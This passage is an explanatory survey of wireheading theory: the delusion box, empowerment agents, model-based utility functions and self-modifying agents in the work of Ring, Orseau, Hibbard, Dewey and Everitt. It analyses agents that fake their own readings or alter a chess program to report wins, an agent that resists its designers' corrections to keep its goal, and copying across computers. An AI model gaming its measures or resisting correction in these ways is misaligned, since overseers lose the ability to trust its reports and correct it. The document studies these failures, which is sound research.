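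**The prediction-seeking agent** scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next reading, so it programs the box to show something predictable. It is likely to discover the box early. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the remaining probability, so learning a fact with a prior probability of p takes about log₂(1/p) errors. If the agent assigns a prior of 1/8 to the box and one in a million to the exact world, it accepts the box after about three errors but needs about 20 to learn the world.

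**The knowledge-seeking agent** tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can by some distant date. It scores higher the less probable its whole history was at the outset. Suppose it initially assigns probability 1/16 to each of eight worlds that contain a box, and the remaining 1/2 to worlds without one. If it uses the box to watch only the output of its own program, it can never tell the eight worlds apart, so the probability of its history stays at 1/2 or more. If it leaves the box alone and studies the world, it can reduce that probability to 1/16.

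In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Orseau explained that an agent can easily fake rewards but cannot gain new knowledge by faking its own readings, because it already knows what it is putting there. He conceded that the 2011 agent works properly only in deterministic worlds and can mistake noise for information, so it might watch a detuned television forever. It might also choose a box that could produce static. Orseau said that a later version, developed with Tor Lattimore and Hutter for worlds that involve chance, avoids this problem.

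Ring and Orseau call their reasoning "arguments" and don't claim full proofs. For the knowledge-seeking agent, they argue only that a version that already knows the true environment will not consistently use the box, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. The arguments make it plausible that a very capable agent with one of the other three goals would prefer the box to the world. They don't show whether a real system has any of these goals, or how often its surroundings offer such an easy way to fake a reading.

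Ring and Orseau also assume at first that neglecting the world is safe, but they then drop this assumption and let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the reward-seeking agent can only stay as it is or become a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and gets no reward. The box already gives the agent the maximum reward, so only the rewriting can reduce its reward, and it behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive. The prediction-seeking agent is in a harder position because it needs information about dangers to live longer, but letting that information in means making prediction errors.

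### An empowerment agent in front of the box

None of Ring and Orseau's four agents seeks empowerment, but the definition of empowerment is enough to work out what such an agent would choose. Suppose the agent's sensor has 16 possible readings and the agent must choose between two rooms that lock behind it. One is a workshop with a machine that the agent can set to any of eight visible positions, which gives it 3 bits of empowerment at a horizon of one step. The other room has only a headset that covers the sensor. The table compares four kinds of headset.

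| What the headset shows | Readings the agent can choose between | Empowerment | Room the agent picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum reward, always | 1 | 0 bits | Workshop |
| Random images | None | 0 bits | Workshop |
| Any of four images, as the agent chooses | 4 | 2 bits | Workshop |
| Any of 16 images, as the agent chooses | 16 | 4 bits | Headset |

The empowerment agent ignores the headset that the reward-seeking agent would want most, because that headset's reading is constant and the agent can't control it. It goes to the headset only if it can produce more distinguishable readings there than in the workshop.

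A sensor with 16 readings allows at most 4 bits, and a fully programmable headset reaches that limit in one step. The workshop could at best match the headset, for instance if the agent could use the machine to build things that produce the other readings. That would take time, so a short horizon favors the headset.

Empowerment measures what the agent *could* bring about, so the agent might guard the headset for years without putting it on. In Ring and Orseau's set-up, the box goes wherever the agent goes, so if the box is fully programmable, every state has the maximum score and the agent has no preference among successors. The same happens with a sensor that records the agent's actions.

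An agent that counted world states would still be attracted to the headset, because the headset's setting is part of the world state. A headset with 16 settings therefore scores 4 bits of state empowerment too. The same is true under definitions like the one in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025), which describes empowerment as information between actions and future states. A goal about a particular lamp avoids the problem because changing the headset's setting doesn't light the lamp. For an agent that counts options, the designer would have to decide which parts of the world state to include.

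Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that the two motives can occur in one agent. They study Self-AIXI, a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions, and interpret one term of its objective as a form of empowerment. In their account, such agents seek states with many options and try to keep those options. If so, a universal agent could seek a programmable box for both the reward and the options it provides.

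### Goals about the world the agent infers

One reply is to keep the agent's goal from depending on readings alone. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed an agent with a set of possible utility functions and a probability for each, which it updates from experience. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, instead applies the goal to the agent's picture of the world. The agent first infers a model q from its history h of actions and readings, and then computes

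u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) u_q(h, z), summing over z

Here z is a possible history of the model's hidden states, and u_q scores it. The agent averages these scores, weighting each history by how likely it believes that history is.

In the lamp example, the agent's history includes the act of taping up the photo. Its model predicts that a covered camera will read "lamp on" whether or not the lamp is on, so the reading doesn't raise the probability that the lamp works. Hibbard stresses that this requires the history to include actions. A goal defined only on readings must give the same score to a real lamp and a photo that looks just like it.

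Hibbard tests the idea in two small worlds. In one, a bit takes a new random value every fourth step. The agent can see the bit unless its delusion box is on, and it scores a point each time it guesses the bit's next value correctly. An agent that watches the bit is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the fourth, for an average of 0.875 points per step. An agent that always keeps its delusion box on is right only half the time, so the agent has a reason to look at the world.

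However, once the agent knows when the redraws happen, it only has to look once after each one and can leave the box on for the other three steps without losing a point. The example therefore rules out permanent use of the box but not temporary use. Hibbard notes a similar limit for deterministic worlds, where an agent with an accurate model no longer needs any readings. He also says that his case rests on examples, not on a proof for a broad class of agents.

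#### Tying the goal to a variable

Before the agent has learned a model, its designer doesn't know what variables the model will have. Hibbard proposes writing the goal as a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", and letting the agent search its model for a match. This requires some prior knowledge of the world, and the description may match nothing in the model or several things.

Hibbard's agent picks the model with the best combination of fit and simplicity, so it leaves out a hidden dial that never affects a reading. An instruction to put the dial at position 3 then matches nothing in the model. It can be matched only if the dial affects some later reading, such as a sound.

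Hibbard expects real agents to keep learning, which may also change or break the match between goal and model. Suppose an agent ties "the lamp is on" to one variable and later discovers that the lamp has two bulbs. Its model no longer contains the old variable, and the description doesn't specify whether one lit bulb is enough. The designer could specify a rule for such cases in advance, but would have to anticipate how the model might change.

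An inferred goal can also be wrong if the inference is wrong. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself in the head while trying to dry his hair. It argues that agents with inaccurate models will have serious failures much simpler than faking their own readings. That is true, but computing the goal from the model adds another way to fail, because the agent can misread its goal as well as its surroundings.

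#### What happens after the last reading

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extend AIXI to a wide class of goals over entire histories of actions and readings, including earlier proposals by Hibbard and Orseau. Some of the environments that AIXI considers stop predicting readings after a certain point. Wyeth and Hutter compare interpreting the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies with interpreting it as ignorance about what comes next.

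In an example where the agent can die, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but has an even chance of killing the agent and ending the history before the reward arrives. If the reward at step t has a weight of 2⁻ᵗ, always taking action 1 is worth 1 and always taking action 2 is worth 2/3. This calculation assigns zero value to the steps after death, which makes sense for an agent that wants rewards. But a lamp can stay lit after the agent has died, so an agent that wants the lamp on needs a score for histories that end. Wyeth and Hutter's framework allows such scores, but someone has to choose them.

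### Judging a future self

An agent that can alter itself must also decide how to rate the agent it would become. Orseau and Ring's work on self-modification describes an offer called the *simpleton gambit*, in which the agent gets a larger reward than it could earn in any other way but must turn itself into something that can only repeat a default action. According to the *Simpleton Gambit* entry in the reference pages of LessWrong, an online forum, a utility-maximizing agent accepts a genuine offer but does very badly if it accepts a false one.

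For example, suppose the agent could earn 50 on its own and is promised 100 through the gambit. It accepts if it thinks the offer is more likely than not to be genuine. An empowerment agent refuses however much is promised, because accepting would leave it with only one action and therefore 0 bits of empowerment.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, compare three ways an agent could rate changes to itself. In their example, a chess-playing agent discovers a bug that lets it replace its goal with one that gives the top score to everything. Suppose it now wins 60% of its games and would win 1% after the change, because the new goal would give it no reason to play well.

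| Agent | Whose goal scores the future | Whose policy it expects to follow | Rating if it stays the same | Rating if it changes its goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Future self's | Present self's | 0.6 | 1 |
| Ignorant | Present self's | Present self's | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Realistic | Present self's | Future self's | 0.6 | 0.01 |

The hedonistic agent changes its goal. The ignorant agent is indifferent to changing itself, so it may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent keeps its goal because it predicts that its future self would otherwise act badly by its current goal. Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will switch only to policies that are also optimal by the original goal, at least in the situations it reaches. Hibbard had already proved that an agent that changes itself only for a strict gain will not change. The newer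 theorem also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily.

The proof assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do, which would be difficult for an agent rewriting complex code. The result is also not reassuring if the original goal was wrong, because the agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct it. The proof doesn't rule out the delusion box either. Everitt and colleagues point out that their chess agent might still alter the chess program to report wins, since this changes the agent's readings and leaves its goal intact.

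An agent that is still learning what to want can make a mistake by judging futures by its present goal. *Value learners & wireheading* describes how Dewey's agent instead weights each possible future by the goals it would consider likely if that future came about. In the paper's example, a drone can take your sandwich to your home or your workplace. Suppose the drone thinks there is a 60% chance that you want the sandwich at home, and expects you to send a message soon saying which you want. If it treats 0.6 and 0.4 as fixed values for the two places, flying home at once scores 0.6, while waiting and following the message scores 0.6² + 0.4², or 0.52. If it scores each delivery by what it will then know you want, waiting scores 1.

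Dewey's agent and the hedonistic chess agent both judge the future by the goals they will have later. The goal of Dewey's agent changes with evidence about you, while the chess agent picks its new goal because it is easy to satisfy.

### New sensors for an agent that counts options

Everitt and colleagues' theorem does not directly cover new sensors, because it assumes that self-modifications don't affect the agent's readings, but their distinction between present and future standards still applies. Suppose the agent at the two doors can install a night camera that shows the dial, or a recorder that adds a list of the agent's actions to every reading. The table gives the agent's best score in either room with a horizon of two steps, counted from inside the room.

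| What the agent counts | No change | Night camera | Action recorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings of its present sensor | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Readings of whatever sensor it will have | 1 bit | 2 bits | 4 bits |
| States of the dial and the lamp | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |

If the agent calculates its score with its present sensor, it gains nothing from the camera and wouldn't give up anything to get it. If it uses its future sensor, the camera doubles its best score and makes the left room the better choice. The usual formula for empowerment takes the sensor as fixed, so it doesn't determine which calculation is right.

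Counting future readings seems to give a sensible result for the camera, but it favors the recorder even more. With the recorder, two steps with four actions give 16 possible lists, or 4 bits, in either room, although the agent has learned nothing about the world and can do no more to it. Choosing the recorder is like the chess agent's goal of scoring everything highly, because in both cases the agent does better by changing the measure. Counting present readings prevents this, but then the agent assigns no value to better eyesight.

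An agent that counts present readings can still benefit from a new sensor. At the panel with the hidden switch, a sensor that shows the switch before the agent acts raises the agent's score from 0 bits to 1, even though the score still counts only the view of the lamp. The agent would give up resources for that sensor but not for the night camera. Hibbard suggests that agents with goals about their inferred world may likewise want to improve their ability to observe, because better information helps them reach those goals.

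A designer could therefore let new readings inform the agent's choices without adding them to the score. The agent would then benefit from seeing the switch but not from the recorder. However, it would also never come to value control over the dial for its own sake. To allow that, the designer would need a rule for which new readings count toward the score, such as only those that report something outside the agent.

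Building a successor also raises the question of whose readings count. Suppose the agent builds a robot that can see the dial and will turn it on command. The formula treats the robot as part of the builder's environment, so if the robot works silently in the dark room, it adds nothing to the builder's score. If the robot calls out the dial's position and the builder can hear it, the builder can distinguish four results, which is 2 bits. If the builder shuts itself down once the robot is ready, the builder's score falls to 0, however many options the robot has.

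A designer who wants the robot to count as a continuation of the builder has to specify this, and the builder then has a reason to give the robot whatever sensors score best, including an action recorder. Deciding what counts as a continuation may be difficult. In the MIRI interview, Orseau pointed out that an artificial agent could copy itself and spread its parts over many computers and robots, and asked how anyone could still identify it as a single entity.
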